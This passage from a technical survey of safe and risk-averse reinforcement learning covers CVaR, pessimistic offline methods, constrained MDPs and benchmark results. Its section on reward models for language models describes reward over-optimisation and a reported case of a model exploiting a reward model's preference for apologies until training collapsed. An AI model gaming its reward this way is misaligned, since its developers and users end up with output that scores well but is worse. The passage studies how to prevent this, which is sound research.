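An ordinary Q-value is only an average return, so an agent cannot compute CVaR from it. Distributional methods estimate the whole distribution of returns for each state and action. They update this distribution much as they would a Q-value, using the distribution of the reward plus γ times the return from the next state as the target.

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a network to predict the mean and variance of the return, and assumed the return was normally distributed so that they could calculate its CVaR without sampling. A second network chose actions to maximise CVaR. They tested the method on simulated left turns across traffic and motorway merges. Lower risk levels led to fewer collisions and longer waits for a gap. The risk-averse policies also did better than other methods when the simulation's settings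 changed. Raising only the collision penalty, from 50 to 1,000, produced policies that often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

The normal distribution is a poor choice for modelling rare disasters. A normal distribution with the gamble's mean and variance has a CVaR of about −12 at 10 per cent, close to the true −10, but only about −22 at 1 per cent, where the true value is −100. Assuming a normal distribution also reduces CVaR to the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so unexpectedly high returns again count against an action.

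The formula that Tang and colleagues print has a further problem. For a normal distribution, CVaR is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. That multiple should be about 1.75 at a level of 10 per cent and grow without limit as the level falls, but in their formula it never exceeds 0.8, the correct value for a level of 50 per cent. If their program used the formula as printed, its most cautious setting was much less cautious than the stated level implies.

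Ruszczyński and Zhang choose a measure that is easier to estimate. In terms of rewards, the agent draws a small batch of N possible next states, takes the worst value among them, and averages this over many batches. The gamble scores 6.1 with batches of two and 4.3 with batches of three, so only an agent using batches of three prefers the certain 5. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the score. However, the agent has to draw several next states from the same state and action, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for a physical robot.

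In an eight-step assignment problem with fixed rewards for each match, risk aversion with batches of two lowered the agent's average reward by 0.7 per cent and the standard deviation by 3.8 per cent. In a four-step investment problem, the risk-averse agent sometimes also had the higher average reward. The paper attributes this to caution compensating for a crude model. The advantage disappeared with eight steps.

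Their bound on the total shortfall from the best policy contains the factor N^(H − 1), where N is the batch size and H is the number of steps in the task. With batches of two, this factor is 128 for eight steps and about 524,000 for twenty. They note that no method can avoid exponential growth in general.

Learning about rare events takes many trials, even in a single-step gamble. Estimating the gamble's average to within a standard error of 1 takes about 126 trials. Estimating its 10 per cent CVaR with the same precision takes about 10,000, because nearly all the information comes from the one trial in a hundred that ends in disaster. After 100 trials without a disaster, an agent would probably estimate the 1 per cent CVaR as 0, when it is actually −100.

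## Pessimistic value estimates when data are limited

A risk measure accounts for chance by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, but its estimates may rest on very few observations. Pessimistic methods account for this lack of data by lowering the estimated value of an action where data are scarce, and the reduction shrinks as data accumulate. Researchers developed most of these methods for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset without further interaction. Typical datasets include health records and recordings of human driving, because trial and error would be dangerous in both settings.

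### Why a maximum over noisy estimates is too high

Q-learning's update uses the highest of several noisy Q-values, which tends to be too high. Suppose four actions are each worth 10 and the estimates are 11, 11, 11 and 7. The estimates average 10, but their maximum is 11.

Errors of any origin can cause this bias, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). They proved that if m actions have equal true values and their errors average zero, the maximum is too high by at least

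√(C/(m − 1))

where C is the average squared error. In the example, C is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3, so the bound is 1, exactly the size of the overestimate. The bias usually grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, it averages 0.33 with two actions and 0.82 with ten.

Each overestimate then carries over into the value estimates of the states that lead there. The errors differ between actions and change their ranking, whereas raising every value by the same amount would do no harm. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, on six Atari games. Its value estimates ended up well above the returns it earned, and in two games its scores fell when the overestimates began.

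Double Q-learning reduces overestimation bias by using one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to value it. An action overvalued by chance in one set is unlikely to have the same error in the other. The deep version takes its second set from an older copy of the same network, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that this removes only part of the bias.

### Why a fixed dataset never corrects the error

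An agent that can still act in its environment can correct an overestimated value by trying the action and receiving less reward than predicted. An offline agent can't try the action, so the error remains. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The network gives unrealistic values to actions that aren't in the dataset, and later updates build on those values.

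Experiments on a simulated hopping robot showed that an agent can fail when it learns from data it did not collect. In one test, two agents learned at the same time from the same data, which one of them was collecting. The agent that was not collecting data did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps by a trained expert. It soon began choosing actions that the expert had not taken, because its network overvalued them, and it failed to learn the task. A larger dataset from the same expert might not have helped, since it could still have lacked examples of those actions.

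Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only actions similar to those in the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. In environments without randomness, the tabular version provably does at least as well as the policy that collected the data when starting from any state in the dataset.

### A penalty for small samples

A designer can instead leave every action available and subtract a penalty that depends on the number of samples, n. Suppose action A has averaged 5 over 1,000 samples and action B has averaged 8 over 2. With a penalty of 5/√n, the scores are

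A: 5 − 5/√1,000 = 4.84

B: 8 − 5/√2 = 4.46

The agent picks A. If a third sample of B left its average at 8, B's score would rise to 5.11 and the agent would pick B instead. The agent would also pick B with the original data if the penalty used a constant below about 4.44 instead of 5.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts pessimism with the usual strategy for agents that can explore, adding a bonus for uncertainty. With a bonus of the same size, A would score 5.16 and B 11.54, so the agent would try B and learn its true value. Optimism doesn't have this benefit offline because the agent can't collect the missing data.

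The penalty gives no lasting protection against known dangers. The gamble in the previous section returns 8 on average but loses 100 one time in a hundred. After 10,000 samples, a penalty of two standard errors is only about 0.22, so the gamble still ranks above a guaranteed 5.

The size of the penalty is critical when the data do not show a danger. After 50 trips without a collision, the delivery robot estimates the value of its risky route at 12. A penalty of 5/√50 lowers this only to 11.29, still above the safe route's known return of 10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, accounts for the full range of possible returns, from −100 to 12. At 95 per cent confidence it gives a penalty of about 19, which lowers the risky route's score to about −7, so the robot takes the safe route.

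### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the penalty to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, it calculates

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + estimated average of V̂(s′) − Γ(s, a)

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, V̂(s′) is the pessimistic value already calculated for the next state, and Γ is the penalty. The algorithm then picks the action with the highest Q̂ in each state and uses that Q̂ as V̂(s) when calculating values for the previous step.

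The penalty Γ must, with high probability, be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step. When it is, Q̂ never exceeds the true value of taking the action and then following the agent's policy. At the last step, the estimated reward is too high by at most Γ, so subtracting Γ removes any overestimate. At earlier steps, the estimated values of the next states are correct or too low, and the penalty covers any error in estimating their average.

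This lower bound also limits how much return the agent gives up. The true value of its policy is at least the pessimistic value, and that is at least as high as the pessimistic value of the best policy, because the agent picked the highest scores. The best policy's pessimistic value can fall short of its true value by at most twice the penalties along its path. The agent's loss is therefore at most

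2 × the average sum of Γ(s, a) along the best policy's path

The bound on the loss depends only on the data along that path. Suppose the path has ten steps, each with a penalty of 5/√n, where n is the number of times the step appears in the dataset. If every step appears 10,000 times, the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1. If one step appears only four times, the bound rises to 2 × (9 × 0.05 + 2.5) = 5.9.

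Without the penalty, an agent is harmed by gaps in the data elsewhere, a problem Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. Suppose one action is worth 1 and appears 100 times in the data, while 100 other actions are worth 0 and appear once each, and the noise in each result has a standard deviation of 1. The highest result among the worthless actions will be about 2.5, so an agent that picks the action with the highest average will almost always pick a worthless one. If the agent subtracts a penalty of 3/√n, where n is the number of times an action appears, the good action scores about 0.7 and the best-scoring worthless action about −0.5.

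When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on the method's guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task. If the data cover the best path well, four times as much data halves the bound on the loss, apart from logarithmic factors.

The guarantee is of little use when the dataset covers no good path. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm raises any negative score to zero. If data are so scarce that every action scores zero, the algorithm chooses among them arbitrarily. Cohen and Hutter's agent would ask its mentor here, but an offline agent has no mentor.

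A penalty based on the full range of returns can also be far too large. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends basing the penalty on the variance of the next value instead. In a task of 100 steps, that value can range from 0 to 100. If its standard deviation is only 5, with 100 samples the range-based penalty is about 10 and the variance-based penalty is about 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

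Relying on variance is risky when disasters are rare. After the delivery robot's 50 trips without a collision, the variance in its data is zero. A proper variance-based bound includes another term that depends on the full range of returns. If a programmer left that term out, the robot would stay on the risky route.

### Conservative Q-learning

Counting samples is impractical when states are camera images or joint angles, because the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a term to the quantity that the network minimises during training:

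loss = α(average Q under μ − average Q in the data) + ½ × average squared temporal-difference error

Here μ is a policy that favours actions with high Q-values, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The added term lowers the values of actions that μ is likely to choose and raises those of actions in the data. The two effects cancel for actions that are equally likely under μ and in the data.

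For a table with a single state, the loss is smallest when

Q(a) = target − α(μ(a)/b(a) − 1)

where b(a) is the share of the data in which action a occurs. Suppose the targets are 5 for A and 8 for B, the data contain A 90 per cent of the time, μ picks B 90 per cent of the time, and α is 0.5. Then A gets 5 − 0.5(0.11 − 1) = 5.44, and B gets 8 − 0.5(9 − 1) = 4. The policy μ has an average value of 4.14 under these figures, compared with 7.7 under the original targets.

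In the example, the average value of the policy is too low, as intended, but the value of A is higher than its target. This is consistent with the lower bound that Kumar and colleagues prove, which applies to the value of the agent's policy in states that appear in the data, not to every Q-value. Without the term that raises values in the data, every Q-value would be a lower bound, but the estimates would be more pessimistic than necessary.

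The bound requires a large enough α and a policy that changes slowly between updates. The proofs cover tabular, linear and some neural-network value functions, but not deep networks in general. Once deployed, the agent may also reach states that are not in the dataset, where the bound does not apply.

The size of the reduction depends on an action's share of the data, not on the number of samples. In the example, B loses the same amount whether its 10 per cent share is 2 samples or 2,000. In theory a larger dataset requires a smaller α, so the agent will remain too pessimistic unless the designer lowers α as data accumulate.

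The original experiments with conservative Q-learning used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On a walking robot with a mixture of random and expert data, conservative Q-learning scored 91, while the best of five other methods scored 3. In two large mazes it scored about 15, while every other method scored 0. On some datasets it had no advantage over imitation, which copies the actions in the data. On a hopping robot with a mixture of mediocre and expert data, imitation scored 112 and conservative Q-learning scored 111.

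Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted and actual returns on three datasets from the hopping robot. Their method underestimated the return by 7 to 43 points. A common alternative, taking the minimum of several networks' estimates, overestimated it by about 2,500 to 885,000 points, even with 20 networks.

### The minimum of several critics

That alternative came from agents that learn online. Many of them use one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate Q-values. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, trained two critics and used the lower estimate in each update:

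target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

The agent uses the lower of the two critics' value estimates, so it uses 3 for an unfamiliar action valued at 8 and 3, and 4.9 for a familiar one valued at 5.1 and 4.9. The minimum may be too low, but this is considered much better than an overestimate, because an agent tends to choose overvalued actions, which passes the error on to earlier states, and to avoid undervalued ones. However, an offline agent never discovers that it has rejected a good action.

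An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, increased the number of critics. If the critics' estimates are normally distributed, the lowest estimate is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with 2 critics, 1.5 with 10, and 3 with 500. The critics agree more closely on actions in the data, so adding critics mainly penalises unfamiliar actions.

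This succeeded where Kumar and colleagues had found that the minimum failed, but some hopping tasks required 200 to 500 critics because the critics were too similar. If all the critics' estimates rise in the same direction as an action moves away from the data, the estimates will match without any evidence that they are right. An and colleagues added a term that penalises this similarity, which reduced the number of critics needed to fewer than 50. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) instead reduces the number by training on larger batches of data.

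Over 18 D4RL tasks, the diversified critics averaged 85.2, the plain minimum 84.5, conservative Q-learning 73.7 and imitation 49.9. The plain minimum scored 9.5 on a task in which a robot hand had to align a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations to learn from. On the same task, imitation scored 25.8, conservative Q-learning 35.2 and the diversified critics 52.1. Agreement between critics was therefore least reliable on a very small dataset, where an agent most needs a measure of uncertainty.

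### Uncertainty penalties in learned models

An offline agent can also learn a model of its environment and practise inside it. This can take the agent beyond the actions in the data, but it may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, the robot will plan a route through it. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourage this by changing the reward inside the model to

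r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the error in the model's predictions and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In their proof, the difference between a policy's return in the model and in reality equals the sum, over all steps, of the errors in the expected value of the next state. If u is never smaller than the model's error and λ is large enough, the penalties add up to at least this sum, so the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, λ = 9 is sufficient. An error estimate of 0.1 then lowers the reward at that step by 0.9, almost as much as the largest possible reward.

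In practice, Yu and colleagues calculate u from the variance that the learned model predicts, so u may underestimate the true error. A related method, MOReL, ends the simulated run when uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO's gradual penalty lets the agent take a few uncertain steps and return to states the data cover well, if the reward outweighs the penalty.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains expert behaviour, although in theory a well-calibrated penalty should lead only to safe improvements.

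### Recent results and the cost of pessimism

Newer methods clearly outperform conservative Q-learning on the standard benchmark. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares conservative Q-learning with CQ2L, which adapts its restrictions to estimated uncertainty. The table also includes the diversified critics' 2021 scores. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert, and "replay" data were collected while training such a policy.

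| Task | Conservative Q-learning | CQ2L (2026) | Diversified critics (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, medium | 47.0 | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| Hopping robot, medium | 65.3 | 90.2 | 101.6 |
| Walking robot, medium | 81.2 | 87.4 | 92.5 |
| Walking robot, medium replay | 80.9 | 93.0 | 87.1 |

The scores in the last column come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the scores suggest that methods from 2021 had already achieved much of the improvement over conservative Q-learning. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its less conservative method directly with the diversified critics and other ensembles, and reports similar or better scores on simulated robots.

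Pessimistic methods can also perform worse than imitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tested several methods on a problem whose best policy is known. An agent without pessimism achieved 24.7 per cent of the optimal value, because 200 rounds of updates compounded its overestimates. Conservative Q-learning achieved about 92 per cent and imitation 96.8 per cent. The data came from a policy that was already close to optimal, which favours imitation. When the data came from a more random version of that policy, conservative Q-learning stayed near 92 per cent.

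Results with simulated robots were less stable. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random data grew. The formula for a single state suggests that this happens because a policy that favours good actions incurs a large penalty when those actions make up only a small part of the data, even if there are many examples of them.

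*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) relates several of these methods to robust Markov decision processes. For instance, using only actions from the data amounts to assuming the worst about all others. This is sensible for a surgical robot, but it prevents an agent from finding a better treatment than those in the records. The paper develops a Bayesian alternative.

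### Scarce data and a changed environment

All these guarantees assume that the agent will act in the same environment that produced the data. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) drops this assumption. Its algorithm first finds the models that are consistent with the data. For each model, it considers a set of ways the environment might differ at deployment. It then picks the policy with the highest return under the worst combination of model and difference.

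In the earlier example, the delivery robot had 10 collisions in 1,000 trips, which gave an upper limit of 1.7 per cent on its collision rate. Suppose the designer also expects that heavier traffic could raise the rate by half.

| Pessimism about | Collision rate | Value of risky route |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.7% | 10.1 |
| Changed environment only | 1.5% | 10.3 |
| Both | 2.55% | 9.1 |

The safe route is worth 10, so the robot avoids the risky one only if it allows for both problems. With more data, the first margin shrinks towards zero, but the margin for traffic remains. The guarantee holds only if the dataset also covers the states that the best robust policy would reach in the changed environments, as well as those it would reach in the original one.

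### Pessimistic reward models for language models

The same overestimation occurs when developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Responses that the reward model overrates become more common, and the true quality of the language model's output may fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

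*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The original model produces the worst one only 2 per cent of the time and the others 49 per cent each. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. Suppose this feature is 1 for the worst response and 0 for the others. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response looks best. The result depends on how weak the penalty for leaving the original behaviour is:

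| Optimisation | Share of worst response | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (penalty weight 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong (penalty weight 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation helps because the reward model ranks the two common responses correctly, but strong optimisation finds the rare response that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model exploited this until training collapsed.

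According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern persists across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it, but each round helps less than the last. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the pattern to a shift in the data. The reward model learns from the original model's responses, which the trained model's responses resemble less and less as training continues. Even unlimited data from the original model may therefore not lead to the best policy.

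A pessimistic reward model gives lower scores where it is uncertain. The usual approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three rules for combining them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models score the worst response in the example at 0.64, 0.30 and 0.20. The mean is 0.38 and the minimum is 0.20, both below the best response's score of 0.54. If all three models share the flaw and score the worst response at 0.64, none of the rules lowers its score. This is a serious weakness because models trained on the same comparisons may all learn to overrate apologies. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from such ensembles as partial.

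*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes using a single reward model to predict a distribution of scores, then applying a formula to convert that distribution into one effective reward. This avoids training several models, but it also depends on how accurately the model represents uncertainty.

Some pessimistic methods that learn from human preferences also have theoretical guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) applies pessimistic value iteration to rewards learned from people's choices. The penalty must cover errors in the learned reward as well as in the transitions, but the loss still shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as it does when the agent observes rewards directly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends pessimism to a method that trains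 a language model on people's comparisons of responses, without a separate reward model. Unlike earlier pessimistic versions of this method, it does not require information about how developers collected the responses.

Even with these methods, a high score is not enough evidence that the system is good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the final system with new human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

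### Harm that the reward leaves out

A lower bound on reward does not guarantee safety if the reward omits the harm. Suppose the delivery robot's designer rewards only fast deliveries, so every trip on the risky route earns 12, even if the robot hits someone. After 10,000 trips, subtracting a penalty of 5/√n gives the route a score of 11.95. This is a valid lower bound on the reward, but the robot still causes a collision on one trip in a hundred. More data would only shrink the penalty and raise the route's score.

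An agent that stays close to its data can still cause harm, because familiar behaviour can be harmful. If the human drivers in a dataset often speed, an offline agent has plenty of evidence about speeding and little reason to avoid it. The designer has to measure harm as well as reward, and when data are scarce, adjust the estimate of harm upward rather than downward as with reward.

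## Maximising reward within a cost limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives the agent a second signal, cost, which measures harm separately from reward. The designer sets a budget d, and the agent looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the average return and C(π) is the average discounted sum of costs. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* set out the theory.

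Suppose the delivery robot's reward again leaves out collisions, but the designer adds a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of one collision per thousand trips. The risky route, which earns more reward, causes one collision per hundred trips, so the robot may take it on one trip in ten.

A designer who includes harm as a penalty in the reward has to choose how heavily to weight it, and a small error can change the behaviour completely. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned a high reward but incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A cost limit is easier to set because it is the amount of harm the designer will accept, and it keeps its meaning if the units of reward change.

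### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The usual way to solve the problem turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative. The combined objective is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The constrained problem can be viewed as a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy exceeds its budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within its budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to J(π). The policy with the highest guaranteed L is therefore the solution to the constrained problem.

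The problem is easier with λ fixed, because λd is then a constant and the rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. Let g(λ) be the highest L that any policy achieves for a given λ. g(λ) is never below the best return within the cost limit, because any policy that meets the limit has an L at least as high as its return. The lowest value of g(λ) equals that best return exactly if the agent may choose actions at random.

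Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as a linear programme using a table x(s, a) of how often, after discounting, a policy takes each action in each state. Return is the sum of x(s, a)r(s, a), and cost is the sum of x(s, a)c(s, a). The programme is linear because both sums are linear in x and a weighted average of two policies' tables is the table of some randomised policy. A computer can solve it exactly if the problem is small and the transition probabilities are known.

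In larger problems, primal-dual methods search for the policy and the multiplier together, in a loop:

1. Improve the policy, using r − λc as the reward.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost, Ĉ.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a step size.

The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.

### Two policies and a budget of 20

Suppose an agent has two policies and a cost budget of 20. Policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 30, and policy B earns 6 at a cost of 10. Policy A exceeds the budget, while policy B uses only half of it. If the agent uses each policy half the time, it earns 8 on average at an average cost of 20, which is the highest reward it can get within the budget.

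| Multiplier λ | Score of A (10 − 30λ) | Score of B (6 − 10λ) | Score of the equal mix (8 − 20λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent prefers A when the multiplier is below 0.2 and B when it is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, A, B and every mix of them score 4, so a fixed penalty cannot by itself select the equal mix. The multiplier is still useful because it measures how much reward one more unit of budget would add. If the budget rose from 20 to 21, the agent could use A 55 per cent of the time and earn 8.2, a gain of 0.2.

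The loop does not settle on the mix either. With η at 0.015 and λ starting at 0, the agent picks A twice, which raises λ to 0.3. It then picks B, which lowers λ to 0.15, and from then on it alternates between A and B. Over time it uses each policy equally often, but when training stops, the agent is left with either A, which breaks the limit, or B, which earns less reward than the limit allows.

Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomised policies with problems that have several constraints, but here a single constraint is enough to make a randomised policy necessary. If the designer wants a policy without randomness, a penalty may fail to select the best one. Suppose a third policy has a reward of 7.5 and a cost of exactly 20. It is the best non-random policy within the cost limit, but no value of λ gives it the highest score, because A scores higher when λ is below 0.25 and B scores higher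 when λ is above 0.15.

An average limit also allows individual runs to exceed it. If the agent tosses a coin before each run, half of its runs cost 30, which is 50 per cent over the limit. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a limit even permits safety violations in every run if they are small enough on average. They consider this unsuitable for a self-driving car, where a single collision is unacceptable.

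### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep a neural network close to its budget at every update, not just at the end. They use the advantage A(s, a), which is the Q-value of an action minus the average value of the current policy in that state. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. From the current policy π_k, CPO looks for a new policy that maximises the average of A(s, a), subject to

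C(π_k) + (average of A_C(s, a))/(1 − γ) ≤ d

average divergence from π_k ≤ δ

The first condition predicts the new policy's cost. The second keeps the new policy inside a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the old policy where the prediction should be reliable. The prediction would be exact if the average were over the states that the new policy visits. CPO has data only from the old policy, so it averages over the states that the old policy visited.

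Even this problem takes too much computation to solve directly for a large network. CPO therefore approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, and the divergence as a quadratic function. It then shortens the proposed step until estimates from the sampled data satisfy the limits on both cost and divergence.

Suppose the current policy has a cost of 18, the limit is 20, and the largest allowed step in the best direction for reward would raise the cost by 4. CPO can take half of that step or turn towards a direction that adds less cost. If the current cost is 30 and no allowed step lowers it by more than 4, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to reduce the cost.

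Achiam and colleagues proved that the cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. This guarantee can be very weak. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at only 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. It also applies to the exact update, not to the linear approximation.

In their experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit for a simulated point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, doing much better than the bound guarantees. A primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In one task, the cost jumped when the robot learned to run, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but substantially reduced the return. CPO avoids the slow adjustment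 by calculating the multiplier from scratch at every update.

In most of these runs, the researchers also added a safety margin to the cost, which was a learned prediction of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. CPO therefore limited a total larger than the true cost.

### Oscillating multipliers

The loop in the two-policy example oscillates because its multiplier responds only to accumulated excess cost. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes the same cycle in neural networks. Once the policy is within the cost limit, the multiplier falls, reward dominates the updates again, and the policy drifts back over the limit.

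In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering, which is to set the multiplier with a PID controller. The controller adds two terms to the accumulated excess. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess, and the derivative term responds to a rise in cost, so the penalty can grow before the policy reaches the limit.

The augmented Lagrangian instead adds a penalty proportional to (C(π) − d)² near the limit. In the two-policy example with λ at 0.2, this breaks the tie, because only the equal mix has a cost of exactly 20. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) tested this method for fine-tuning language models with a limit on each training example. The best augmented version had a violation score of 2.50, compared with 3.54 for the best standard one. In a document-ranking test, the augmented method's results stayed stable when the multiplier's step size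 varied a hundredfold. Both tests used supervised training, so they give little evidence of how the method handles the extra noise in reinforcement learning.

SGPC, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds a second multiplier that does not fall when the policy comes back within its cost limit. During training, SGPC samples small changes to each action. If one of the changed actions has a lower predicted cost, SGPC pulls the policy towards it. The second multiplier grows each time this happens, so the pull is stronger if the policy later leaves the safe region.

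### Results on standard benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. They trained each method five times with a cost budget of 25, then ran 500 test attempts. The table shows two of the eight tasks, with the standard deviation after each average cost. SAC, a standard algorithm, and CVPO, another constrained method, both reuse old experience. CPO and CUP learn only from fresh data.

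| Method | Walking: reward | Walking: cost | Navigation: reward | Navigation: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with standard multiplier | 921 | 27.1 ± 36.9 | 20.6 | 21.3 ± 24.4 |
| SAC with PID multiplier | 1,608 | 17.1 ± 22.1 | 26.2 | 26.5 ± 24.0 |
| CVPO | 2,144 | 14.8 ± 15.0 | 26.8 | 24.9 ± 25.3 |
| CPO | 1,520 | 44.9 ± 87.9 | 7.1 | 19.4 ± 41.4 |
| CUP | 2,136 | 119.4 ± 119.2 | 9.9 | 18.5 ± 24.6 |
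| SAC with SGPC | 2,831 | 1.5 ± 3.1 | 25.6 | 12.6 ± 16.7 |

CPO's average cost was above 25 on six of the eight tasks, despite its guarantee. However, every method had the same number of training steps, and Liu and colleagues note that CPO and CUP may need more.

The standard deviations matter as much as the averages. On the navigation task, CVPO met the limit of 25 with an average cost of 24.9, but its standard deviation was 25.3. Costs cannot be negative, so at least one attempt must have cost more than 50, twice the limit. SGPC had a smaller spread, partly because its average cost was only half the limit.

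Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer benchmark in *CRAX*. It runs on graphics processors and simulates up to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times per task and counted it as safe if its average cost was below 25. A method wins if it has the highest reward among the safe methods. All the methods in the table learn from fresh data, and most build on PPO, a standard algorithm.

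| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when over the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy change, like CPO | 6 | 83% |
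| CRPO | Improves reward when within the limit, otherwise cuts cost | 3 | 58% |

The plain multiplier was safe most often, but its rewards were low. The PID version, designed to improve on it, was safe less often. The ranking by reward depends on settings unrelated to safety. On one task, changing PPO's limit on the size of updates raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

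Using fewer training runs also makes the comparison less precise. With two runs per method, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent either side of the average score, compared with 22 per cent for five runs. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from camera images, not even unconstrained PPO.

### Other kinds of limit

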